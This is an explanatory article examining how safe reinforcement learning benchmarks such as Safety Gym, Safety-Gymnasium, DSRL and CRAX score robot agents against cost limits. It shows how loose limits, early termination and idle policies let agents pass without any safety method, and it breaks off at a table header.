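# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks in which the environment does the safety work

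## How constrained reinforcement learning benchmarks score safety

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the environment gives the agent a number, the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain harmful things, such as driving a robot into an obstacle. Researchers mostly test this in simulation, using benchmark suites in which the environment also produces a cost at each step, a number that marks unsafe behaviour. An agent counts as safe if its average total cost per episode is at or below a fixed limit.

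An agent can finish with a low total cost because its episode ended early. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest suites, the hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for every step it spends above a speed limit. An episode lasts 2,000 steps unless the hopper's torso sinks too low or tilts too far, which ends it early. The cost limit is 25. If each speeding step costs 1, a hopper that lunges forward, speeds for 20 steps and hits the ground by step 60 passes with a cost of 20, while one that stays upright for all 2,000 steps but speeds in one step out of fifty fails with a cost of 40.

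The first hopper stayed under its limit because it fell over. Its reward will be poor, but its cost score looks just like that of a robot that learned to hop slowly. The cost score therefore doesn't show why an agent met its constraint.

### The constrained problem

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. An episode is one run of the simulation from a starting state to an end. A termination ends the episode because of an event, such as a fall or a collision, while a time limit ends it after a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent did. In either case, a reset then returns the environment to a starting state, often with the obstacles in new places.

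Most of this research states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a formalism usually credited to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. A CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each change of state given the action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r and a cost function c. The designer adds a cost limit d. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects per episode on average, and C(π) for its average total cost:

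R(π) = E[Σₜ rₜ]  and  C(π) = E[Σₜ cₜ]

Both sums run over the steps t of an episode, and E is the average over starting states and over all the randomness in the policy and the environment. The agent's problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Safety Gym suite in 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against simply subtracting the cost from the reward, because nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce which level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing at all if it is too large. A limit on the cost lets the designer state the safety requirement directly.

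The definition is more permissive than the word "constraint" suggests, because it bounds only an average. A policy with nine zero-cost episodes and one episode of cost 250 has an average cost of 25, and satisfies a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, which bound the probability of a high total, bound the average of the worst outcomes, or set a separate bound for each state. But the suites below all use the average total. Tomilin and colleagues' formal constraint must hold from every starting state, but they check it with the mean cost of 128 evaluation episodes, which is a weaker test.

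The sum includes only steps that take place. Where the environment has termination rules, the agent's behaviour helps determine how many steps there are, which is how the falling hopper passed.

### How the methods use the cost signal

Most of the methods in these benchmarks descend from one of two ideas. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price. They combine reward and cost into one quantity,

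L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

and train the policy to raise L while adjusting the multiplier λ to lower it. In practice this means that λ goes up whenever the measured cost exceeds d, and down, though never below zero, whenever the cost is under d. An agent that breaks the limit therefore finds unsafe steps more and more expensive until it changes its behaviour. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian apply this to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), two standard algorithms that otherwise pay no attention to cost. The price tends to overshoot and swing back, so some later versions adjust λ with a PID controller, the feedback rule that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control.

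Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, carries no price over from one update to the next. It solves a small constrained problem afresh at every update. Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy network and θₖ for their current values. CPO approximates reward and cost by straight lines around θₖ, with slopes g and b, and looks for the new θ that does the following:

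maximise g · (θ − θₖ), subject to C(θₖ) − d + b · (θ − θₖ) ≤ 0 and D(θ, θₖ) ≤ δ

The last condition is the trust region. D measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the old one's, and δ keeps the step small enough for the linear approximations to hold. If the current policy is over the limit and no step this small can bring it back, CPO takes a step that reduces cost. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety-Gymnasium* that the approximation sometimes produces inappropriate updates.

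If the agent's cost stays well under the limit d throughout training, the Lagrangian method and CPO both act like unconstrained methods. In the Lagrangian method, λ falls to zero or stays there, so the agent trains as it would under the unconstrained algorithm the method is built on. In CPO, every step inside the trust region meets the cost condition, so the update is an ordinary reward-seeking one. The agent then passes the benchmark's safety test without any contribution from the safety method.

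### The suites and their rules

Safety Gym set the pattern for later benchmarks. Its three robots are Point, a simple robot that moves in a plane, Car, which has wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be given the task of reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, or pushing a box to a series of places. The environments can contain hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, a step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe in it and 0 otherwise. Every combination of robot and task has three difficulty levels. The nine environments at level 0 contain nothing unsafe and are for debugging. The 18 at levels 1 and 2 make up the benchmark itself. The layout changes at every reset so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe path.

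Ray and colleagues recommend three metrics:

- the average return, meaning the total reward per episode;
- the average total cost per episode, which should not exceed d;
- the cost rate, meaning all the cost from the whole of training divided by the number of steps taken.

Ray and colleagues include the cost rate because a robot that learns in the real world does its damage during training. They acknowledge that it can hide large swings in cost, since a run that alternates between very safe and very unsafe may have the same average as a steady one. In their experiments every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 per episode equals a rate of 0.025 per step. Where episodes differ in length, total cost and cost rate can disagree sharply. The fallen hopper had a total cost of 20 over 60 steps, a rate of 0.33, while the upright one had a total of 40 over 2,000 steps, a rate of 0.02.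 The fallen hopper therefore scores better on total cost, even though its cost rate is more than sixteen times higher.

Any agent over the cost limit d ranks below every agent under it, regardless of reward. The constraint violation score counts only the excess over d, so agents with average costs of 0 and 24 both get the best score, zero, if both are within the limit. The cost rate can still distinguish them, but later suites give it less prominence and report final reward and final cost in their main tables.

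Safety Gym does not fix a cost limit. Ray and colleagues leave it to the designer, and used 25 in their own experiments. To show that the tasks were not trivially safe, they also trained plain PPO and TRPO on the reward alone. These baselines earned high returns by unsafe means. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost above the limit to under 3% of PPO's but kept only 24% of PPO's return. CPO kept 78% of the return, but its cost above the limit was still 59% of PPO's.

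*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, January 2022) collects tasks from earlier papers into one framework built on a free physics engine. It combines four agents (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") with four tasks, giving 16 environments. The agents circle inside a safety zone, gather apples among bombs, reach goals among obstacles, or run down a corridor under a speed limit. Each environment has its own cost limit. Gronauer judges safety only at the end of training, arguing that damage in a simulator hurts nobody as long as the policy is safe before it moves to a real robot.

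In 2023 Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium. They added robots, tasks for several agents, tasks solved from camera images, and a pair of simulated hands. The best-known addition is a set of velocity tasks, in which standard walking, running and swimming models receive more reward the faster they move but incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Ji and colleagues also compared the 16 algorithms in a companion library across 54 environments, again with a cost limit of 25. GUARD, a suite from the same year, also lets researchers combine robots, tasks and constraints.

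Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced DSRL in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It tests offline agents, which learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes and never act during training. Only the finished policy runs in the simulator. They recorded more than 75,000 episodes for 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. They produced most of the data by training safe reinforcement learning agents under a range of cost limits, so the data is partly a product of safety methods. To score an agent, they divide each cost by its limit, so that 1 marks the boundary, and average the result over three different limits. An agent can therefore score below 1 overall and still break the tightest limit.

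CRAX (2026) is the fastest of these suites because its simulation runs on graphics processors. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, including steering around hazards, walking under a low ceiling and keeping chosen legs off the ground. A fall ends the episode for five kinds of robot that can lose their balance, but episodes with the half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) or the reacher (a jointed arm) never end early. In the Pathway task, where a walker must place its feet between hazards, a fall also adds a separate cost, which partly closes the loophole that the hopper used.

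The table compares the suites. Its episode lengths for Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium come from Liu and colleagues and apply to the versions in their collection.

| Suite | Tasks | Episode length (steps) | Termination rules | Usual cost limit | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | Goal, Button, Push | 1,000 | No early endings in the published experiments | 25 | The agent's own experience |
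| Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) | Circle, Gather, Reach, Run | 100 to 500 for Circle and Run; others not established | Not established | Differs by environment | The agent's own experience |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Goal, Button, Push, Circle, Run, Velocity, and others | 500 for Circle; 1,000 for Goal, Button, Push and Velocity; others not established | Not established | 25 | The agent's own experience |
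| GUARD (2023) | Combinations of robots, tasks and constraints | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| DSRL (2023) | 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive | 100 to 1,000 | Not established | 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks; 10, 20 and 40 for the rest | Recorded episodes, mostly from safe reinforcement learning agents |
| CRAX (2026) | Goal, Circle, Push, Velocity, Height, Lift, Pathway, Reach | 200 for Reach; 500 for Lift; 1,000 for Goal, Circle and Height; 2,000 for Push, Velocity and Pathway | Torso outside its permitted range; none for half-cheetah and reacher | 25 | The agent's own experience |

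A cost limit of 25 recurs across benchmarks, but how tight it is depends on the length of the episode and how the environment assigns costs. Over the 1,000 steps of a Safety Gym episode, it allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. In CRAX, it allows 0.125 per step in the Reach task and 0.0125 in the Push task, a tenfold difference. Some environments assign a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, while others assign a higher cost the deeper the robot moves into a hazard.

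### What a pass depends on

The cost that a benchmark reports depends on the method, the rules of the environment, the data that the agent learned from, and the limit, which sets both when the method steps in and what counts as a pass. For example, Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed to satisfy the constraint fully in virtually every Safety Gym environment, but in Bullet-Safety-Gym it finished within the limit in 13 of 16 environments. Both tests used a simplified CPO without the original's cost shaping, so the method was nearly the same on paper.

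Almost everything else changed, including the physics engine, the tasks, the limits and the code. Gronauer also switched off the policy's random exploration for the final evaluation. Gronauer tested each algorithm with a grid of hyperparameter settings, the training options that a researcher fixes in advance, and reported the setting with the best return among those that met the limit. This is a reasonable way to show what an algorithm can do at its best, but it means that an algorithm needed only one passing setting in the grid to pass in the results table. The two papers together do not show whether CPO is a safe method, and they cannot show which of the changes improved its result.

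The same algorithm can pass or fail on the same task with the same cost limit. Ji and colleagues compared their own version of PPO-Lagrangian with an older one on a task in which the Point robot must reach goals among hazards. The older code finished with a cost of 0.77 times the limit, and theirs finished with 1.50 times the limit. Some of that gap may be chance, since reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). Tomilin and colleagues found that, on their easiest level, the 95% confidence interval around a final score extended about 40% of the mean in either direction with three seeds and 22% with five. A cost slightly under the limit in a handful of runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm meets the limit.

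Liu and colleagues observed the environment's effect on safety results. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym both contain a Circle task, with almost identical definitions, yet many of the offline methods that exceed the cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium stay within it in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the episode length alone, and their cost limits and datasets also differed between the two suites.

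Tomilin and colleagues mention in an appendix that on two of their eight easiest tasks, even an agent trained on reward alone stays under the cost limit. Such observations appear in papers with other aims and do not amount to an audit of whole suites. An agent can pass because of the environment or the data rather than the training method when the cost limit is loose, when episodes end early, when the agent learns caution because termination cuts off future reward, when starting states, resets or physics keep it away from danger, or when the training data is already safe.

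## Cost limits that unconstrained or idle agents already meet

An agent can meet a cost limit without a safety method if the most rewarding behaviour incurs little cost. It can also meet the limit by doing almost nothing.

### Loose and tight constraints

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, distinguish loose constraints from tight ones. Let π* be the policy that earns the most reward when nothing limits its cost. In the notation used above, the constraint is

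loose if C(π*) ≤ d, and tight if C(π*) > d

A loose constraint doesn't change the solution to the problem, so an algorithm that ignores cost can still find it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a rule that a walking robot's body must not sink too low. The best walker stays upright anyway, so the rule doesn't change the best policy. Their example of a tight constraint is lava on the floor of a navigation task, which changes the best path to the goal.

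Moving the cost limit can change whether it rules out the policy that is best for reward alone. Suppose a robot delivers parcels for 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. The direct route takes 100 steps, five of which cross a hazard zone at a cost of 1 each. A detour takes 125 steps and avoids the zone. The best policy for reward alone always takes the direct route, which gives ten deliveries and a cost of 50, so it meets any limit of 50 or more and breaks any lower one.

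With a limit of 60, the constraint is loose, and the robot can ignore it. With a limit of 25, the constraint is tight, and the robot makes nine deliveries, five by direct trips and four by detours. With a limit of 0, it makes eight. Below 50, each unit of permitted cost adds 0.04 deliveries, so the multiplier λ in a Lagrangian method should settle at 0.04. Above 50, extra permitted cost adds no deliveries, so λ should be zero.

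A robot that never leaves the depot has a cost of 0 and makes no deliveries. It satisfies every one of these limits.

The hazard zone is the same throughout the example, so a dangerous-looking environment does not guarantee a tight constraint.

### Where an agent that ignores cost passes

Nobody can compute π* for a simulated humanoid, so researchers train an unconstrained baseline and measure its cost. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, which ignores cost, and seven cost-aware methods on every task and level, with ten training runs of 500 million steps for each combination. Under the cost limit of 25, PPO was safe in two of the eight environments at level 1, one at level 2 and none at level 3. The table gives PPO's average cost per episode in each environment.

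| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 | 21.8 | 36.7 |
| Humanoid Height | 20.2 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Point Circle | 45.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Spider Lift | 59.5 | 59.1 | 135.9 |
| Reacher Reach | 84.8 | 74.1 | 105.6 |
| Point Goal | 100.4 | 97.3 | 192.7 |
| Point Push | 227.7 | 368.1 | 461.3 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153.0 | 1,244.7 | 606.5 |

The three passes are Walker Pathway at levels 1 and 2 and Humanoid Height at level 1. In Humanoid Height, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling and incurs more cost the further it rises above the permitted height. In two of the three, PPO also earned more reward than any safety method that passed. It scored 5,230 on Humanoid Height at level 1, against 4,848 for the best safety method, and 10,434 on Walker Pathway at level 2, against 7,461. Tomilin and colleagues note that in the two level 1 environments, the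 methods differ only in reward.

In CRAX, unconstrained PPO exceeded the cost limit in 21 of the 24 environments, usually by a wide margin. But the other three count just as much towards each method's safety percentage, so a method gets credit for passing where no safety method was needed.

PPO's cost is also an imperfect guide to whether a constraint is loose in Sun and colleagues' sense, because PPO may not have found the policy with the highest reward. Another algorithm that ignores cost might exceed a limit that PPO meets. Tomilin and colleagues trained one such algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), on four level 1 tasks, and it exceeded the limit on all four, including Humanoid Height. PPO's results also vary by chance. The Velocity task's levels differ only in the speed limit, which doesn't affect the reward PPO receives, yet PPO's average reward fell from 5,966 at level 2 to 2,583 at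 level 3.

On Humanoid Height at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost never exceeded the limit during training. Its multiplier λ starts at zero and should have stayed there, so the agent should have done about as well as PPO. It earned only 2,793, just over half of PPO's reward, with a cost of 6.4. Some of the gap may be chance, but the update rule could also be responsible. CRAX adjusts λ by comparing the cost per step with the limit divided by the full episode length, which is 0.025 here. A humanoid that falls after 100 steps with a cost of 5 is far below the limit of 25, but its cost per step is 0.05, which is enough to raise λ. If this happened, PPO-Lagrangian lost reward by enforcing a limit that the agent already met.

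### Safety by inaction

Agents like the robot that never leaves its depot have appeared in results since Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian's return there averaged 24% of PPO's but varied widely by robot. Ray and colleagues report 35% with the Point robot, 37% with the Car, and 0% with the four-legged Doggo. With Doggo, its cost above the limit was only 2% of PPO's, so on cost alone the Doggo result looks like one of the suite's successes. Plain PPO learned to walk with Doggo, and Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion.

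PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method in CRAX. It met the cost limit in 23 of the 24 environments and exceeded it by 0.3 in the other. But it earned the most reward among the passing methods in only two environments, no more than PPO, which ignores cost. In one of those two, Point Goal at level 1, FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 to 34.3) but was excluded because its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit.

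A strict limit can make a low reward unavoidable, and comparing methods that stay within the same limit can show whether it does. On Point Push at level 3, PPO-Lagrangian earned 5.8 and FOCOPS earned 40.8, both within the limit. On Reacher Reach at level 3, they earned 18.5 and 125.4. In both tasks, the limit allowed about seven times the reward that PPO-Lagrangian earned. Poor tuning probably explains part of the gap. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced the setting that restricts how far PPO moves in one update from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push at level 1 rose from 25 to 81, and its cost stayed just under 25.

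FOCOPS has the same problem on other tasks. It passed in 20 environments, but nine of those passes came from Spider Lift, Walker Pathway and Humanoid Velocity, where it barely learned to move. Humanoid Velocity sets a speed limit, which a humanoid that hardly moves forward cannot break. At level 1 of that task, FOCOPS scored 228, while PPO-Lagrangian scored 2,443 and also passed.

The most extreme case is Spider Lift at level 3, where a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. PPO earned a reward of 15.6 with a cost of 135.9. Five of the safety methods met the cost limit. Four of them earned a reward of 0.0, and the fifth, P3O, ranked first with 0.1. Perhaps no policy can walk this way, and a reward near zero is the best available. But a robot standing still would incur a cost at every step, because its resting feet touch the floor. A near-zero reward with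 a cost of about 1 would make more sense if the episodes ended almost at once.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit suits costs such as wear or battery use, but not collisions with people, where even one violation is unacceptable. They ran ten existing methods with a limit of zero on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each, and compared them with their own method, SB-TRPO. They also added two metrics. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation. The safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

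The table shows some of their results for the Point robot's Goal task at level 2, the hardest level.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 | −2.2 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

CPO and its relative C-TRPO have the lowest costs, and both would easily meet the usual limit of 25. But their total rewards are negative. The robot earns reward by approaching and reaching goals, so on balance it moved away from them. A stationary robot that started clear of the hazards would have had zero reward and zero cost, better than either method on both measures.

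Wagner and colleagues trace this to CPO's recovery steps, which cut cost and ignore reward until the agent is back under the limit. With a limit of zero, an agent on a hard task is over the limit almost all the time. For example, a corridor might lead to a room with two doors, one with a reward behind it and one with a hazard. The ideal policy enters the room, always picks the right door, and has a cost of zero. An agent that is still learning sometimes picks the wrong door, so entering the room more often would raise its cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that in a problem of this form CPO never increases the probability of entering. If the agent starts out entering half the time, it can never earn more than half the available reward.

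Their measurements fit this account. On the Car robot's Circle task, most of CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were at an angle of about 90 degrees or more to the direction that would increase reward, so they left reward about the same or lowered it. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction at each step, 75% in these experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. Its updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees.

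In Lagrangian methods, a cost limit of zero means that the multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because the cost can never be below the limit. The result then depends heavily on λ's initial value.

The comparison favours SB-TRPO, since Wagner and colleagues designed it for a limit of zero and ran the other methods with a library's default settings, which the library's developers had not chosen for that limit. SB-TRPO still had violations in about a third of its episodes on this task. But the low-cost, negative-reward results do not depend on which method did best.

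A positive reward also doesn't prove that a robot moved. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes the reward for the hopper, the walker and two other robots in the velocity tasks as a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, plus a reward for speed, minus a penalty for effort. In the standard hopper and walker tasks, the bonus is 1 per step, so a robot that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns a reward of about 1,000.

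Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, report scores very close to that. One of their baselines, SIM, learns by imitating its own good episodes and avoiding its bad ones. It scored 990 with the hopper and 993 with the walker, with no speed violations in either case. PPO-Lagrangian's best runs scored 1,705 and 2,947. With the half-cheetah, which gets no bonus for staying upright, SIM scored 257 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 2,787. The most likely explanation is that SIM's hopper and walker had learned to stand still.

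The same check casts doubt on some of Wagner and colleagues' results. On the hopper task, CPO averaged 880 and SB-TRPO averaged 860, both with a safety probability of 1.0, but a stationary hopper would have earned more than either. C-TRPO also had a safety probability of 1.0, but its reward of 4.2 is too low for a hopper that stays standing, which suggests that it fell within a few steps. It is therefore more useful to compare rewards with the reward for doing nothing, which is not always zero.

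### Where the limit of 25 came from

Ray and colleagues introduced the limit of 25 in their description of training settings and gave no reason for it.

Later researchers mostly kept the number. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* uses it on velocity tasks, which are not in Safety Gym. That paper cites Zhang and colleagues (2020) as the source of the recommendation, apparently meaning *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* by Zhang, Vuong and Ross, which introduced FOCOPS.

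To test FOCOPS with different cost limits on speed-limit tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained an unconstrained PPO agent on each task for a million steps, measured its cost, and set the limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of that cost. The PPO agent therefore exceeds all three limits. A fixed limit of 25 doesn't guarantee this, because it isn't based on an unconstrained agent's cost.

Other researchers choose a limit for each task. Chirra and colleagues used 40 for the Goal tasks, 35 for the Push tasks, and zero for the Circle and velocity tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's best run on Point Goal finished with a cost of 34, which is within their limit but above the usual one. PPO-Lagrangian is trained to meet whatever limit it is given, so the higher cost does not mean it was less safe in their experiments. But "satisfied the constraint" means different things in different papers, even for the same robot and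 task.

### Speed limits based on an unconstrained agent

The velocity tasks also set a speed above which a step counts as unsafe. According to the *Safe Velocity* page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, this threshold is half the maximum speed that a PPO agent reached after a million training steps. The constraint is tight almost by design, because an agent that runs as fast as it can will exceed the threshold for most of the episode, while a cost limit of 25 allows speeding in only 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode.

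The speed limits at CRAX's three levels are about 50%, 38% and 25% of an unconstrained PPO agent's top speed. Tomilin and colleagues describe them as 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times a baseline set relative to an unconstrained agent's speed, which could be misread as putting the level 1 limit at that agent's full speed. The level 1 limits are 0.74 metres per second for the hopper, 2.34 for the walker, 2.62 for the ant and 3.21 for the half-cheetah. These match the official Safety-Gymnasium thresholds listed in *V-OCBF* (2025), which are half of a PPO agent's top speed. PPO's costs on Humanoid Velocity, between 607 and 1,245 over episodes of up to 2,000 steps, confirm that the constraint is tight at every level.

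The threshold is half the speed of the agent used to set it, so its strictness depends on how well that agent was trained. That agent trained for a million steps according to the documentation, but ten million according to Chirra and colleagues. More training usually makes an agent faster, which would make the threshold more lenient. Once the threshold is fixed, it becomes stricter as training improves, because it takes away a larger share of the speed that unconstrained agents could reach.

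Setting the threshold this way addresses agents that ignore cost, but not idle ones. A robot that stands still obeys any speed limit, and in the hopper and walker tasks it also earns reward for standing still.

### Easy levels and adjustable limits

Easy environments help researchers debug agents and compare methods. If an agent fails on Safety Gym's level 0, which has no hazards, the fault lies in the learning algorithm or the code, not in the handling of cost. Tomilin and colleagues designed CRAX's level 1 so that most existing methods could learn something reasonable. This makes it possible to compare the methods, which couldn't be ranked if they all scored zero.

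Neither purpose requires counting an easy environment as evidence of safety. Ray and colleagues leave level 0 out of their scores, whereas CRAX's level 1 makes up a third of each method's overall safety percentage. A task can be easy to learn and still have a tight constraint. On Point Goal at level 1, PPO's cost was four times the limit, while three safety methods (PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and CRPO) met the limit with more than 90% of PPO's reward.

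A second defence is that the user can lower a limit that is too loose. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and report that it adapted to each limit in all environments. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced reward considerably more than raising it by 10 increased it. This is good evidence that the limit can be used to control PPO-Lagrangian, but they did not repeat the test with the other methods.

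PPO ignores the limit, so the table of its costs also shows how it would have done in this test. At a limit of 35, it would still pass the same three environments. At 15, it would fail on Humanoid Height at level 1 and Walker Pathway at level 2, and its cost of 15.0 on Walker Pathway at level 1 would equal the limit. Lowering the limit therefore fixes most of the problem in CRAX, though Walker Pathway would need a limit clearly below 15.

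No single limit suits every task, however, because PPO's costs at level 1 range from 15 to 1,153. A limit of half PPO's cost, in the style of Zhang and colleagues, would be 7.5 on Walker Pathway and 577 on Humanoid Velocity. PPO would exceed both limits, but the second would let the humanoid speed for more than a quarter of a full episode, which is hard to call safe. A limit relative to the baseline ensures that the constraint affects the agent, but whether an agent within the limit is acceptably safe depends on what the cost stands for.

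Wagner and colleagues object to positive cost limits because a researcher who tunes the limit until the agent learns has turned a safety requirement into a training setting. They estimate that an agent needs a limit of about 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the velocity and Circle tasks. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15, the existing methods became much less safe on the velocity tasks and Car Circle without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

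Still, a limit of zero produced the agents that moved away from their goals. Lowering the limit makes it harder for an agent that ignores cost to pass, but an idle agent passes at any limit. A stricter limit also reduces the reward that other agents can earn, which makes them harder to distinguish from the idle one.

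## How early termination lowers the measured cost

A robot that stands still can keep its cost low for a whole episode. A robot that falls over, like the hopper described earlier, can also have a low cost because the fall ends the episode. If no step costs more than 1, an episode of T steps costs at most T. With the usual limit of 25, a robot that falls within 25 steps passes even if every one of those steps is unsafe.

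A robot that falls early can meet a cost limit even if it is unsafe more often than a robot that exceeds the limit. Suppose each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is between 20 and 30. A robot that is unsafe on half of its steps and falls after 40 steps has a cost of 20, so it passes. Another robot that is unsafe on only 3% of its steps and stays up for all 1,000 has a cost of 30, so it fails, although the first robot was unsafe almost 17 times as often per step.

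A policy's average cost is its average episode length multiplied by its cost rate:

C(π) = E[T] · ρ(π)

ρ(π) is the total cost over many episodes divided by the total number of steps. A limit of d on the average cost per episode therefore allows a cost rate of d / E[T] per step. For d = 25, that is 0.025 when episodes last 1,000 steps and 0.625 when they last 40. A safety method is meant to lower ρ(π), but shorter episodes can also bring the average cost under the limit. Whether a shorter episode is safer depends on what ended it.

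### Violations, falls and successes

Some environments end the episode at the first violation. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an episode's total cost is then at most 1, and the average cost is the share of episodes that contain a violation. A cost limit of 25 would have no effect, since no agent could exceed it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a more suitable limit of 0.05. Its CPO and PPO-Lagrangian baselines incur a cost of 1 for each fall and none for reaching the time limit, so they are allowed a fall in one episode out of 20.

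In the speed-limit tasks, cost accrues only when the robot exceeds the speed limit. A fall adds no cost, and it ends the episode, so no more cost can accrue. This is the most misleading case, because a fall lowers the measured cost but would damage a real robot.

Success can also end an episode, and then the lower cost may be legitimate, because a delivery robot that has arrived has no more hazards to cross. Here the cost rate can be the worse measure. Suppose two robots each spend 10 steps in the same hazard zone on the way to the same address, and one arrives after 100 steps and the other after 500. Both have a total cost of 10, which is right because they did the same job with the same exposure to danger. But their cost rates are 0.1 and 0.02, so the slower robot looks five times safer.

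### Which benchmark tasks can end early

The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists only one way for an episode of a Goal task to end, the limit of 1,000 steps. When the agent reaches the goal, the episode continues and, as Ji and colleagues describe, the environment moves the goal to a new random place. The same happens in the Push tasks. Two agents' total costs in a Goal task therefore cover the same number of steps.

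In Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, some robots can lower their cost by falling and others can't. The robots come from Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning environments, and the Safety-Gymnasium documentation refers readers to that library for details. According to Gymnasium, a hopper episode ends after 1,000 steps or as soon as the hopper is "unhealthy", which includes the same falls that end an episode in CRAX. This early termination is on by default, and a user can turn it off with one setting. The library's half-cheetah and swimmer episodes never end early.

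For Bullet-Safety-Gym, Gronauer gives a maximum episode length of 250 steps for the ball, 500 for the car and the drone, and 1,000 for the ant. Gronauer describes no rule that would end an episode sooner, so it is unclear whether an episode ends when the drone crashes or the ant falls. Over a full episode, the cost limit of 25 in the Circle and Run tasks allows the ball an average cost of 0.1 per step and the ant only 0.025.

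Driving simulators can have some or all of the three kinds of early ending. The *Termination Conditions* page for URBAN-SIM, a simulator of city streets, lists separate rules for ending a wheeled robot's episode on collision, on arrival and when time runs out. It is unclear whether the MetaDrive tasks in DSRL end in the same ways.

Researchers also change the rules of existing tasks. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, used versions of three button and pushing tasks that an earlier group had modified to speed up training. They write that violations "incur safety costs or terminate the episode", but don't specify which happens in which task. They argue, with some justification, that the comparison remains valid because every method faced the same tasks. But if collisions end episodes, a method whose robot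 collides sooner has less time to accumulate cost, so the rule could affect the ranking as well as the scores. Costs from a modified task also can't be compared with costs from the original, where episodes run for 1,000 steps.

### Short episodes in the hopper's speed-limit task

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, examined the effect in Safety-Gymnasium's hopper velocity task. They trained five methods for ten million steps, with three seeds each and a cost limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collect ten episodes between updates. The other three build on SAC and collect one episode at a time. SAC-Lagrangian uses a multiplier, SAC-LB replaces it with a smooth barrier penalty, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average.

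Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian looked safer than SAC-LB because it had a lower cost per episode, but its episodes were also much shorter, and its longest unbroken stretches of speeding took up a larger share of them. Eckel and colleagues plot the early costs and episode lengths without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the cost difference came from falls ending episodes early.

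The table gives their numbers for training and for the final policies. EMCC, their measure of unbroken unsafe stretches, is higher when those stretches are longer relative to the episode. The cost rate covers all of training. The final reward and cost come from ten episodes after training, averaged over the three seeds.

| Method | EMCC, first third of training | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate in training | Final reward | Final cost |
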